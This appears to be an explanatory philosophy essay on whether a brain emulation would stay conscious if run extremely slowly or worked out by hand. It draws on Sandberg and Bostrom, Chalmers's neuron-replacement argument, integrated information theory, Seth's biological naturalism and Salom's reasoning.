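# Would a simulated mind be conscious if it ran very slowly or was worked out by hand?

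## The question and what running slowly means

A simulated mind is a computer program that copies, step by step, what goes on in a brain. Philosophers of mind disagree about whether such a program would have experiences or only behave as if it had them. Many who expect experiences make two assumptions that they don't always distinguish. The first is that a mind on silicon chips would be as conscious as a mind in nerve cells if both went through the same steps. The second is that the mind on the chips would be just as conscious if it went through those steps a million times more slowly. An argument that the material makes no difference may not show that speed makes no difference.

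Suppose engineers scan a woman's brain and write a program that stores a few numbers for every neuron and every connection between neurons, along with rules for how those numbers change from one millisecond to the next. The program also simulates a kitchen, a friend and a cup of coffee, so it needs no outside input once it starts. On a fast machine it runs 1,000 steps a second, so a second in the simulated kitchen takes a second of real time. The friend asks how the coffee is, and the woman answers that it is too bitter. The engineers then run the program again from the same starting point, at one step a century. Every number takes the same values in the same order, but the second in which she tastes the coffee now takes 100,000 years. If she experienced any bitterness in the first run, does she experience any in the second?

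In this debate, a system is conscious if it has any experiences at all or, in the usual phrase, if there is something it is like to be that system. A person tasting bitter coffee is conscious in this sense, and the cup presumably is not. Consciousness does not require intelligence or speech, so a mouse in pain would count. A program that beats everyone at chess might not.

The program in the example simulates a mind in a demanding sense, because its states and transitions correspond one by one to those of the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) call this "emulation" in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at step t and I its inputs. A rule f gives the next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a rule g gives the behaviour, O(t) = g(x(t)). Another system simulates the brain, in their weaker sense, if it starts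 from a matching state and gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if its own rule for the next state is also f, up to a relabelling of the states.

The letter t in these formulas counts steps, not seconds, so the formulas would be the same whether each step took a microsecond or a century. Sandberg and Bostrom consider an emulation successful if it produces the same behaviour and results as the original, "possibly with a speed difference". But they were defining success in engineering terms, and their workshop set aside theories of mind, so their allowance for a speed difference is not an argument about consciousness.

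The standard mathematical model of a computer, the Turing machine, also leaves out duration. It is an abstract device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one step at a time, following a fixed table of rules. A very small one adds 1 to a number written as a row of strokes. If the square under the reading head holds a stroke, the head moves one square to the right; if the square is blank, the head writes a stroke and the machine stops. Starting at the left end of three strokes, it takes four steps and leaves four strokes. The table specifies the order of the steps but not how long each one lasts. Sandberg and Bostrom base the possibility of brain emulation on the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can compute every function that a physical system can compute. If brain activity is such a function, some Turing machine can compute it. They note that whether anyone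 could do so in practice is a separate question.

An abstract computation, such as a Turing machine described in a textbook, does nothing until a physical system carries it out. The relation between the two is called implementation. For example, suppose a staircase lamp has one switch at the top and another at the bottom. Flipping either switch changes the lamp, so the lamp is on for exactly two of the four possible settings, and the wiring implements the logical function "one or the other but not both". The match has to hold for all four settings, including any that nobody uses. A photograph of the lamp doesn't implement the function because it matches only one setting.

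Computational functionalism is the view that implementing the right computation is enough for consciousness. On this view, if the woman tastes bitterness because her brain carries out a certain computation, anything that carries out the same computation tastes bitterness too. Critics reply that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, and many of them cite John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man follows rules for handling Chinese symbols without understanding any of them.

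### Material and speed as separate claims

Substrate independence is the claim that whether a process is conscious does not depend on the material that carries it out. Speed independence is the claim that it also does not depend on how long the process's steps take by an outside clock.

A person can hold either one without the other. Imagine a neuroscientist who believes that an experience arises only when signals from different parts of a system meet within a few tens of milliseconds, and who believes this of chips as much as of neurons. She accepts the simulated woman in the fast run and rejects her in the slow one. A biologist might hold the reverse pair of beliefs. He thinks that only living cells can feel, so no silicon copy convinces him at any speed. But if a surgeon could cool a living brain so that every reaction in it ran a thousand times slower, all in proportion, he would expect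 the patient to go on tasting her coffee. (Real cooling would not do this, because reactions respond unequally to temperature. The belief is coherent anyway.)

A computational functionalist's answer depends on what they count as the computation. If a computation is an ordered series of states, as with a Turing machine, then the fast and slow runs carry out the same computation, and a functionalist must give both the same verdict. But timing can also be part of the task, as it is for a car's airbag controller, which fails if it gives the right answer a minute late. A functionalist who thinks of minds this way can say that the slow run carries out a different computation, and need not call it conscious.

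Speed and material are hard to separate in practice. People working with pencils could never match a brain's speed, so someone who doubts only that slow processes can be conscious will reject every mind worked out by hand, and will seem to others to be objecting to the use of pencil and paper. Arguments that proceed by many small changes need the same care. In *The hard problem and the measurement problem*, Salom (2020) reasons in this way from a brain that obeys classical physics to the writing of a long row of digits. A reader who rejects the conclusion still has to work out which step she rejects.

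### What the simulation argument assumes

One of the best-known arguments about simulated minds relies on both claims but states only one. Bostrom (2001), in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, an early version of the paper he published in 2003, argues that at least one of three propositions is true: humanity will very likely die out before it reaches a technologically mature "posthuman" stage, posthuman civilisations hardly ever run simulations of their own history, or we almost certainly live in such a simulation. If mature civilisations exist and run many of these simulations, simulated people vastly outnumber all others, so someone who can't tell from the inside which kind she is should think she is probably simulated.

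Bostrom says explicitly that the count works only if simulated people have experiences. He assumes substrate independence, but in a limited form. His argument requires only that a computer running a suitable program would in fact be conscious, not that this is a necessary truth. It still works if the program has to replicate a human brain's processes down to single neurons. He makes no similar statement about speed. His remark that the argument needs no assumption about "the time-scale" is about how many years the technology will take to arrive.

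Yet he estimates that a computer with the mass of a large planet, at 10⁴² operations a second, could run the entire mental history of humankind in less than 10⁻⁷ seconds, so whole lives would begin and end in that time. He also says the director of a simulation could skip back a few seconds and rerun them if someone inside had noticed an error. He therefore presupposes speed independence, at least for speeding up, without defending it.

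Bostrom's argument probably does not depend on this speed. His figure is wrong, because the draft's footnote counts 3 million seconds in a year instead of nearly 32 million. With that corrected, and with his highest estimate for a single brain, 10¹⁷ operations a second, the run would take about 16 millionths of a second, which is still extremely fast. But the same computer could instead run 10²⁵ brains at once at the ordinary human pace, far more than the 10¹¹ people he estimates have ever lived. The simulated histories would then take as long as the real one did, and simulated people would still outnumber everyone else. Someone who thinks consciousness requires the brain's own tempo can therefore accept the argument and give up only the machine's speed. The argument also does not require a slow mind to be conscious, since all of Bostrom's machines run fast.

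### Three kinds of slowness

"One step a century" is a loose description, and quite different machines fit it.

In uniform slowing, every part of a system slows by the same factor. Suppose a machine has a small processor for each neuron, all working at once, and every signal and switching operation now takes k times as long. Gaps of 10 and 30 milliseconds between events become 10k and 30k milliseconds, so the second is still three times the first. The order of events, their overlaps and all the ratios between durations stay the same. Each event takes longer by an outside clock, and the system's timing changes relative to anything that has not slowed with it. This is why the kitchen has to slow down along with the woman. For a slower emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom would slow the model of the environment comparably, which also divides the environment's computing demands by the same factor.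 In a closed simulation, which contains both the mind and its surroundings and takes no input after the start, everything slows together.

Serial emulation changes more than speed, because one processor works out in turn what happens at the same time in the brain. The processor keeps two lists, one for the old state and one for the new. For each of the 100 billion neurons, it reads what it needs from the old list and writes the neuron's next value in the new one. Once every neuron has been updated, the new list becomes the old one. Because each calculation reads only from the old list, the processor can take the neurons in any order and get the same result. This method preserves the sequence of complete states and the dependence of each state on the one before it, but it does not preserve simultaneity, since two neurons that fire together in the brain may be updated years apart.

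Ratios between durations can go too, depending on the method. Sandberg and Bostrom describe two. A time-driven program advances by a fixed small interval dt and updates every neuron each time, whether or not anything has happened to it. An event-driven program keeps a queue of coming events, mainly the spikes with which neurons signal to one another, and jumps straight to the next. For N neurons that each fire F times a second and have p connections apiece, the work in one simulated second is roughly

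- time-driven: c_U·N/dt + c_P·F·N·p
- event-driven: (c_U + c_S + c_Q)·F·N·p

where the c's stand for the costs of single operations such as updating a neuron or putting a spike in the queue. In the event-driven formula, F multiplies everything. If the woman burns her tongue and her neurons fire twice as often for a second, the machine needs twice as long for that second as for a calm one. A silence of 50 milliseconds, on the other hand, costs it no more than a silence of one. The program still has the simulated times right, as numbers in its memory, but those numbers no longer match proportional stretches of the machine's own time.

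A serial emulation doesn't have to be slow. A fast enough processor could update all 100 billion neurons one at a time and still finish each simulated millisecond within a real one. The objection that the neurons no longer act simultaneously applies to this machine too, so it is separate from any objection about speed.

The remaining kind of slowness comes from pauses between steps. Each step runs at its ordinary pace, and then everything stops until the next. Events within a step are unchanged, including which ones happen at the same time, and the steps keep their order. The proportion of activity to rest changes, and during the rest the system only stores its state, on a disk or on paper. Ordinary computers do this on a small scale when an operating system shares a processor among several programs, stopping and restarting each one many times a second. Few people would think that a few idle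 milliseconds could affect whether a simulated woman tastes her coffee. A century of idleness between steps strikes many people differently, but anyone who wants to treat the two cases differently needs to explain at what point the length of the pause starts to matter.

### How slow the slow cases are

Estimates of the computation in one second of brain activity differ by many powers of ten, partly because researchers were estimating different things. The usual unit is the floating point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a form like scientific notation. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain does. He finds anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷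 plausible and thinks it unlikely (below 10%) that more than 10²¹ are needed. A machine could perform that well with an inner organisation quite unlike a brain's, so his figure is not an estimate of the computation needed to copy a brain.

Sandberg and Bostrom do estimate the computing needed to copy a brain, at several levels of detail. A model whose smallest units are whole populations of neurons also needs 10¹⁵ operations a second. A spiking network, which follows the signals of each neuron, needs 10¹⁸, and a model of the electrical state of every small compartment of every neuron needs 10²². AI Impacts (2015), a research project that collected such figures, reports that participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop found the levels at 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ most plausible, which makes 10¹⁸ the low end of the range. These estimates are all rough. Sandberg and Bostrom call theirs "quite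 debatable", and the entries in their row for the spiking network (10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations each, 1,000 steps a second) multiply to 10¹⁹ rather than 10¹⁸.

People could also do the work with pencils, at one operation a minute each. A year has about 526,000 minutes, so one person would need 1.9 billion years for 10¹⁵ operations, a bit under half the age of the Earth. If eight billion people shared the work evenly, each would have 125,000 minutes of it.

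| Operations in one second of brain activity | One person | Eight billion people | Slowdown with eight billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 1.9 billion years | 87 days | 7.5 million |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.9 trillion years | 238 years | 7.5 billion |
| 10²² | 19,000 trillion years | 2.4 million years | 75 trillion |

These times are too short because they leave out sleep, mistakes and the work of fetching the numbers. In the spiking model, each of the eight billion people would look after about a dozen neurons with some 125,000 connections, and every time one of those neurons fired, that person would have to send a message to around 10,000 addresses. Carlsmith warns that the number of operations per second is often not the bottleneck even for computers, and Sandberg and Bostrom single out communication between processors as the main difficulty for large networks. Communication would be far harder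 for a crowd passing slips of paper.

In the coffee example, a simulated second has a thousand steps, and each step takes a century. At 10¹⁸ operations per simulated second, each step requires 10¹⁵ operations. Under uniform slowing, 100 billion small processors would each spend the century on a single update. In a serial emulation, one processor would have to do about 317,000 operations a second to finish the step in a century, and a cheap modern chip is many times faster than that. With pauses, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which Carlsmith puts at about 4×10¹⁷ operations a second, could in principle finish the step in 2.5 milliseconds and then stand idle for the rest of the century. Humanity working with pencils would need 87 days for the same step, about 400 times faster than the slow run.

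### How fast real brain simulations run

Actual simulations of nervous tissue are also slow, though most are nowhere near that slow. In November 2025 researchers from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle presented a model of a whole mouse cortex that they had run on the Fugaku supercomputer. It has nearly 10 million neurons, each with hundreds of compartments, and 26 billion synapses, the connections between neurons. GeekWire reported that each simulated second took at most 32 seconds. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told the site that slowdowns of thousands of times are not uncommon for models this detailed, even much smaller ones. Fugaku has more than 158,000 computing nodes, so each handled around sixty neurons. The machine worked partly in parallel and partly in sequence, so its slowness was a mix of kinds.

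Older runs on Sandberg and Bostrom's list support Arkhipov's point. Around 2006, a network of 22 million neurons with only six compartments each took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second. In the most extreme run on the list, from 2005, Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10¹¹ simple neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on 27 ordinary processors. One simulated second took 50 days, a slowdown of 4.2 million. He could not store the 10¹⁵ connections, so his program regenerated them whenever it needed them, which is why Sandberg and Bostrom consider the model ill suited to brain emulation. Still, his network ran less than twice as fast as eight billion people with pencils would on the 10¹⁵ estimate, so speeds of this order also occur outside thought experiments.

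Other groups now work at human scale. At Expo 2025 in Osaka, the Japanese research institute RIKEN presented a project that uses Fugaku to reproduce about 86 billion neurons. Markus Diesmann's team at the Jülich research centre in Germany has shown that a spiking network with the 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections of the human cortex can run on the supercomputer JUPITER, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Oamenii de știință se pregătesc să simuleze creierul uman*, citing *New Scientist*. Speed depends on size and detail, so the mouse cortex's factor of 32 does not apply to these models.

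None of these teams claims to have copied a mind. The Allen Institute's announcement, *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (Dueweke, 2025), calls the mouse model a virtual copy of a whole cortex, but Arkhipov was more careful. He told GeekWire that building a brain model on a supercomputer does not make it complete or accurate. His own model lacks plasticity, the ability of a brain to rewire its connections, and the effects of neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole circuits behave. It also has only a crude version of what the senses deliver. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex told *New Scientist*, in connection with the Jülich project, that researchers can make simulations the size of a brain but cannot simulate the brain itself.

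No one seems close to running a human brain on a computer. Scientists at Stanford announced plans for a "digital twin" of the human brain in November 2026, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes five years of data collection ahead and open questions about whether the plan can work. In Asimov Press's *Building Brains on a Computer*, a writer who had spent a year on a 175-page report about the subject expects the first human brain on a computer within a few decades and rules out the next few years. No one knows how fast it would run. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom found that most models ran a hundred to a thousand times slower than biology. They attributed this mainly to researchers' habit of choosing a model that fits the computer they have and then waiting as long as they can tolerate. They therefore thought that even early emulations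 of a whole brain would likely run close to real time.

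## Whether the material of a mind matters

No one can yet copy a brain and question the copy, and its answers would settle little, since a copy that felt nothing would give the same ones. Philosophers have therefore argued about material using a thought experiment in which a surgeon replaces a living person's neurons with artificial parts one at a time. Zenon Pylyshyn discussed a case of this kind in 1980, in a short reply to John Searle. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, developed it into a detailed argument for substrate independence. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the bitterness of coffee.) Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, calls it perhaps the strongest argument for that view, but argues against it.

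### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers defends the principle of organizational invariance, according to which any functional isomorph of a conscious system has exactly the same kind of experience, whatever it is made of. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they have the same functional organization, at a grain fine enough to determine everything they are disposed to do, and are in corresponding states. A system's functional organization consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on inputs and on the earlier states of all the parts. Chalmers means the principle as a law of nature. He grants that an isomorph without experience is conceivable, but he thinks the laws of our world rule it out.

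His example is a man at a basketball game who sees bright red and yellow uniforms, hears the crowd and has a throbbing headache. The surgeon replaces one of his neurons with a silicon chip, fitted with tiny converters that turn incoming chemical and electrical signals into digital ones and back again. When a neighbouring neuron goes too, the two chips can connect directly. The operation continues until no neurons remain. The argument then runs:

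1. For every neuron there could be a chip that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
2. With such chips in place, the man's behaviour, including everything he says about his experience, stays the same at every stage.
3. If the all-silicon man has no experience, it either vanished suddenly at one replacement or faded over many.
4. It is very unlikely that it vanished suddenly.
5. It is very unlikely that it faded.

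So the all-silicon man very probably has experiences.

Some philosophers doubt the first premise. Mogensen cites Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao for the hypothesis that only neurons and the cells around them could have a brain's fine-grained organization. Chalmers replies that in that case no silicon isomorph exists, and his principle, which is about isomorphs, remains true. This reply protects the principle but doesn't help anyone who hopes to use it to argue that a simulated mind would be conscious, because if chips can't do what neurons do, the operation never produces an all-silicon man.

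The case for the fourth premise is that a sudden loss of experience would be odd. If it happened, a surgeon could switch a whole field of experience on and off by exchanging one neuron, or even a few molecules within it. Chalmers objects that any cut-off would be arbitrary, and that the laws of nature would have to contain a jump unlike any in known physics.

Most of the dispute concerns the fifth premise. Chalmers calls the man halfway through the operation Joe. If experience fades, Joe sees tepid pink where he used to see bright red, and his headache has shrunk to a twinge. Yet he still praises the bright uniforms in front of him and complains about his head. He is sincere and reasons as well as ever, but he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing and has no way of finding out. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe of a rational, conscious person.

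Searle had imagined a different case of a patient with some of his neurons replaced by chips. The patient notices that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in the system could produce the patient's horror, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before and the chips are only copying the ones they replaced. If the patient did think "I'm going blind", that thought could not depend on anything happening in his head.

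Some real people are badly wrong about their own experience. Patients with Anton syndrome, for example, are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers sets them aside because their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's works as well as ever. Ned Block objects, in a passage Mogensen discusses, that this begs the question. If Joe's introspection is completely wrong, that looks like a malfunction, and Chalmers can deny it only by assuming that a mind is working properly as long as its functional organization is intact. Mogensen thinks the objection exposes a gap in the argument, though he would not be surprised if someone filled it.

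Mogensen's own solution doesn't challenge Chalmers's claim about introspection. He supposes that an experience is a pattern of activity spread across a brain. As chips replace more of the brain, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. He compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace with gold, a speck at a time. At some point there is no fact about whether a bronze of Aristotle stands on the pedestal, though there is certainly no bronze of anyone else. Likewise, there may be no fact about whether Joe has his vivid experience, though he definitely has no fainter one. If so, the experience doesn't fade, no particular swap definitely ends it, and no one who is definitely conscious is wrong about what they are experiencing.

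This reply needs two contested assumptions: that consciousness allows borderline cases, which Chalmers doubts, and that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to the whole, a view known as holism. Without holism, a surgeon could replace Joe's visual neurons first and leave him with sounds and a headache but definitely no visual experience, while he still talked about red uniforms. Chalmers accepts holism, with some caveats. Mogensen adds that some of the best reasons for rejecting holism come from theories on which activity at the back of the brain can be a visual experience without being available for report. Anyone who believes those theories already has grounds to doubt the fifth premise.

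Chalmers's second argument also covers the possibility that the silicon man has different experiences. Suppose the man sees red where his silicon counterpart sees blue. Somewhere in the series there must be two systems that differ in at most a tenth of the brain but have noticeably different experiences. The surgeon builds the silicon version of that tenth, installs it beside the living tissue and adds a switch. Each flip changes what the man sees from red to blue or back, but he notices nothing. Chalmers finds these "dancing qualia" even less credible than fading ones.

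Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, disagrees. He finds it not at all absurd that introspection would miss a real change if the signals returning to the front of the brain are exactly the same before and after the flip. Chalmers expects the patient to report a constant red, and thinks it would be hard to dispute that evidence seriously. But Schwitzgebel would expect the same report, so carrying out the experiment would not decide between them. Mogensen notes that by 2010 Chalmers had come to regard the fading qualia argument as stronger than the dancing qualia argument.

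Chalmers offers both as plausibility arguments, not proofs. They show that someone who thinks silicon can't feel has to accept something strange about introspection, borderline cases or the laws of nature. In Mogensen's version, this is fairly easy to accept for those who already think of experience as a kind of brain activity.

### Why the argument stops at real time

Chalmers's definition of functional organization, like the formulas for an emulation, leaves out durations, so a copy of a brain counts as an isomorph of the original even if it runs a million times slower. Mogensen requires isomorphs to "realize corresponding states at corresponding times", which could mean the same clock times or only the same places in the sequence.

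Even if the definition allows slow parts, the operation can't use them. A neuron responds to signals that arrive close together, so a signal that comes a second late is a different input. Suppose the surgeon uses chips that take a thousand times as long as neurons to respond. The first few might do no harm, because a brain can spare a few neurons. After enough replacements, the man would stop talking about the game or anything else. His behaviour would have changed, so the second premise would be false and we could conclude nothing about his experience from the argument.

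This matters when Chalmers extends the argument, rather quickly, from chips to tiny people who each do the work of one neuron. He says they could instead be of normal size and work outside the skull by radio. They then take over one another's tasks, keeping written records, until one person does everything. He concludes that the system has experiences if its causal organization survives, even among marks on paper. But people can't work as fast as neurons, and that one person would have to do the whole brain's work in real time. The argument may apply to a person with superhuman speed, and so to a serial emulation that runs as fast as a brain, but it doesn't apply to someone working by hand at ordinary human speed.

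Chalmers noticed part of this gap. In discussing dancing qualia, he concedes that no one can put a circuit from a much slower system into a normal brain and expect it to work. He proposes slowing the whole system first and then running the experiment. He says this leaves open, at most, that a change of speed might invert qualia, and that it would be "quite arbitrary" if speed could do so when nothing else could.

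The gap is wider than he suggests. In the first stage of his proposal, a surgeon somehow slows every process in the man's brain by a factor of a million. In the second, the surgeon replaces the slow neurons with slow chips. The replacement argument supports only the second stage. If the slowed brain has no experiences, the replacements lead from one unconscious system to another. No one in the series has a faded experience to be wrong about, so the fifth premise doesn't apply. Reversing the order doesn't help, because if the surgeon fitted fast chips first and then slowed their clock, the slowing would still be a change of speed without any replacement.

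The neuron swaps vary the material but keep the timing of signals fixed, so they aren't evidence that timing makes no difference. The claim that a whole system could be slowed down and stay conscious needs a separate argument. Calling any limit on timing arbitrary is a weak argument on its own. A neuroscientist who sets the limit at tens of milliseconds has a reason for choosing it. She may be wrong, but her limit isn't arbitrary in the way that a line drawn at the four-billionth neuron would be.

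### Simulated storms

Critics extend the comparison with a simulated storm, which makes no one wet. They argue that a simulated furnace doesn't heat the room and a simulated stomach doesn't digest food, so we shouldn't expect a simulated brain to feel anything. Searle's view supports this comparison. He holds that brains produce experience through their causal powers, as stomachs digest through theirs, and that a program doesn't have such powers just because someone can interpret its symbols as neurons. His Chinese room argument supports the same conclusion. According to Chalmers, Searle also pointed out that water pipes or wind machines could have the same organization as a brain, and assumed that they would not be conscious.

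Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, give a detailed functionalist reply. They agree that calling something a brain simulation doesn't make it conscious, and that simulated water leaves the computer dry. But inside the simulation, that water can float a simulated body, dissolve simulated salt and cool simulated skin. Whether a brain simulation is conscious depends on what consciousness is. The simulation lacks consciousness if consciousness depends on the chemistry of neurons, but if it depends on causal organization and the running machine really has that organization, then the machine is conscious and doesn't merely represent consciousness.

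A reader commenting on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a LessWrong post, argued that a simulated hurricane gets no one wet, but a simulated calculator really does add. So the hurricane comparison persuades only those who already think consciousness resembles wetness more than addition. The calculator comparison likewise persuades only those who already think of experience as a kind of computation.

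Kanai and Ma state their reply as a theorem. One of its conditions is essentially Sandberg and Bostrom's requirement for an emulation, that once every relevant state of the brain is matched to a state of the machine, both must follow the same rule from each state to the next. The states must also be real causal divisions in the machine, and its responses to interference must match the brain's. If a machine meets all these conditions, and if consciousness depends only on this kind of organization, then the machine is conscious in the way the brain is. Kanai and Ma acknowledge that this result follows almost immediately from the definitions. The theorem is useful because it requires critics to say which part of the organization a simulation lacks.

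Speed matters little on either side of the storm comparison. A simulated storm gets no one wet however fast it runs, and a sum that takes a year is still a sum. For Searle, running a program is therefore not enough for consciousness at any speed. A living brain slowed evenly might keep the powers that produce experience, but his view doesn't guarantee this, because he doesn't say exactly which powers those are. A slow machine can be an emulation and can satisfy Kanai and Ma's rule for matching states, but they don't commit to the view that speed is irrelevant. They say that many bizarre systems fail their conditions, and give a lack of "temporal density" as one possible reason. They also allow that if consciousness requires continuity in time, a machine must reproduce that continuity.

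### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory gives a more specific account of what a simulation might lack. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, start from features that they think every experience has, such as being unified and definite, and ask what a physical system must be like to account for them. They conclude that its parts must have causal power over one another. For example, if the stairway lamp with two switches is on, the switches must be in different positions, so the present state of one part rules out some past states of the others. Φ ("phi") measures how much of this power the whole would lose if it were cut at its weakest link. According to the theory, a larger Φ means more consciousness. Among overlapping systems, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious, and the comparison covers every possible choice of parts and length of time step.

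In integrated information theory, a program's Φ is irrelevant because a program is a description rather than a physical system. Tononi and Koch compare a simulated brain to a simulated giant star, which doesn't bend space around the computer. The computer is as real as any brain, but an analysis of its Φ has to start from its transistors and wires. They suspect that an ordinary digital computer would break up into many tiny systems of low Φ, each working at the speed of the computer's clock, however faithfully the program copied a brain. In a Turing machine, all the causal power would be in the moving head. Kanai and Ma report that Findlay and colleagues argued in more detail for a similar result in 2024, that a stored-program computer can match another system's function completely without matching its experience.

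Under integrated information theory, a silicon brain could be conscious, but running the right software would not be enough to make it so. Tononi and Koch think that hardware physically wired like a brain, rather than programmed to simulate the connections, might one day approximate our level of consciousness.

Integrated information theory also gives an unusual reply to Chalmers's fourth premise. Tononi and Koch predict that if a surgeon gradually weakened the 200 million fibres between the two halves of a brain, at some point one very small further change would split a single experience into two. The Φ of the whole brain would fall smoothly until it dropped below that of each half, and each half would then have its own experience. A smooth change in Φ can therefore produce a sudden change in experience, though only because the theory holds that, among overlapping systems, only the one with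 the highest Φ is conscious. Chalmers could call that rule the brute discontinuity he objected to. Tononi and Koch answer that many principles in physics pick out a maximum or minimum.

Because the theory specifies a length of time step, it might seem hostile to slow minds. Tononi and Koch think the relevant step for human consciousness is probably around 100 milliseconds, with neurons as the parts. But they derive that length from where Φ is greatest, and do not set it in advance. They don't discuss slowed neurons, though their definitions suggest an answer. Suppose that every physical process in a brain slows by a factor k. Whatever the brain would have done in a time τ, it now does in kτ, with the same probabilities. Φ depends on those probabilities, both in the intact system and after the cut, so

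Φ_slow(kτ) = Φ_normal(τ).

The maximum has the same value but occurs at k times 100 milliseconds instead of 100 milliseconds. In the slow run from the coffee example, where each millisecond takes a century, one step of experience would last 10,000 years. A physical network of neurons slowed in this way would be exactly as conscious as before, but the program in the original example would not be conscious at either speed if it ran on an ordinary computer.

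The result depends on everything slowing down together, including the molecules. If only the signals between neurons slow down, fast processes continue inside each part, and Φ might be highest among those processes. A network with one processor for each neuron could have this problem if its transistors switch in nanoseconds and then wait a century for the next update. The theory's rule would then exclude any experience at the slow scale, even though the wiring was right.

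Kanai and Ma reject the assumptions that lead to this exclusion. They ask why the units should be transistors, since some combination of transistors might better capture the machine's own organization. They also leave open whether a system can be conscious at several time scales at once. If it can, a slow mind could exist on fast hardware whatever the transistors are doing. They don't claim to have disproved the exclusion rule, and they accept that whether a simulation can be conscious depends partly on it.

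### Consciousness as a property of living things

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) argues for biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and challenges the idea that computation is sufficient for consciousness. He does not claim that consciousness requires neurons. He considers conscious AI unlikely along current trajectories, but more plausible as systems become more like brains or living things.

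The view challenges the first premise of the replacement argument. Brain cells keep themselves alive as well as passing signals. According to the summary of an interview with Seth, *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, some neurons interact specifically with metabolism, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to include metabolism too. If so, a chip that copied only a neuron's electrical behaviour would not fully replace it. A better chip might reproduce every effect of metabolism on signalling without having a metabolism of its own, but a biological naturalist can say that simulated metabolism doesn't keep anything alive.

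Functionalists reply that either metabolism affects what the rest of the brain does, in which case a good enough replacement must reproduce those effects, or it doesn't, in which case consciousness could disappear without changing what the person thinks or says. Kanai and Ma accept that a simulation fails if some biological feature is essential, but they ask what that feature contributes that another medium could not. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, is sympathetic to Seth's approach but observes that most of the properties Seth explores may not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence*, another response to Seth, goes further, calling it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness could be made of.

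Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, also restrict consciousness to living systems, but for different reasons. They treat experience as fundamental, matter as its outward appearance, and self-maintaining life as the physical sign of a conscious subject. They call substrate independence a debatable metaphysical hypothesis, not a scientific fact. That is fair, since the replacement argument provides no laboratory evidence for it, but their own view is just as much a debatable metaphysical hypothesis.

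Apart from Seth's separate argument about time in living systems, tying consciousness to life gives no direct reason to think that slow experience is impossible. It does make the surroundings important, because a living cell has to repair itself at least as fast as heat and chemical damage break it down. A cell running a million times slower would die if the damage continued at its ordinary rate. If the damage slowed by the same factor, the cell would stay alive, and a biological naturalist could expect a brain made of such cells to go on having experiences.

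## The argument that slowing cannot be noticed from inside

Replacing neurons one at a time leaves open whether a whole system could slow down and stay conscious. The usual argument that it could is that nobody inside could tell. If the simulated woman's kitchen clock and coffee slow down exactly as much as she does, the coffee cools as fast as ever by that clock, and she has no other clock to check. The roboticist Moravec wrote in *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (1998) that the relationships inside a self-contained simulation are the same whether its program runs slowly, quickly or intermittently, and that only outside observers notice a change of speed. Salom gives a more careful version as one step in a long argument.

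### Salom's route to the slow computer

Salom, a physicist in Belgrade, wants to cast doubt on what he calls the neuroscience postulate, not to show that slow computers are conscious. The postulate says that classical physics, with its deterministic laws and a world made only of matter, is enough to explain how the brain works and how consciousness arises. He draws consequences from it until they look unbelievable. He calls them theorems, though he puts the word "proof" in quotation marks. Anyone who finds a conscious slow computer absurd can therefore blame the postulate, as Salom does for his final result.

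Salom starts from the behavioural theorem. According to this theorem, if two agents react to the world in effectively the same way, report the same sorts of inner states and can discover and discuss their own experience without prompting, then either both are conscious or neither is. Salom imagines Data, the android from *Star Trek*, with human emotions added, standing next to Brent Spiner, the actor who plays him. No instrument detects experience in either of them. If matter is all there is, Salom argues, Spiner can't have an extra ingredient that Data lacks. Someone could still insist that experience depends on a particular feature of the nervous system, but Salom thinks that unless they judged by behaviour, they would have no better evidence than someone who said it depends on being born with a spleen.

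This step is weak, even before speed is considered. A physicalist can say that experience is a certain kind of internal process, as digestion is, and that two agents could behave alike while their internal processes differ. Salom answers that no experiment could confirm which process matters. That limits what anyone can know, but a claim can be true even if no one can confirm it. Those who reject the behavioural theorem can instead use Chalmers's narrower principle, which compares only systems with the same functional organization. It applies here because a brain simulation copies the brain's functional organization as well as its behaviour.

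If the brain is a finite deterministic machine, a powerful enough computer can calculate its responses and control an android that behaves like a person. By the behavioural theorem, the android is as conscious as a person. The computer's location makes no difference to the behaviour, so it can be in another building and communicate by radio. One computer can also control several androids. At a chosen moment, the computer replaces the signals from the androids' sensors with calculated ones that closely match the real surroundings. The bodies keep moving for a while, but they no longer affect anything in the computer, so the engineers can switch them off. This leaves a closed simulation with conscious androids in it.

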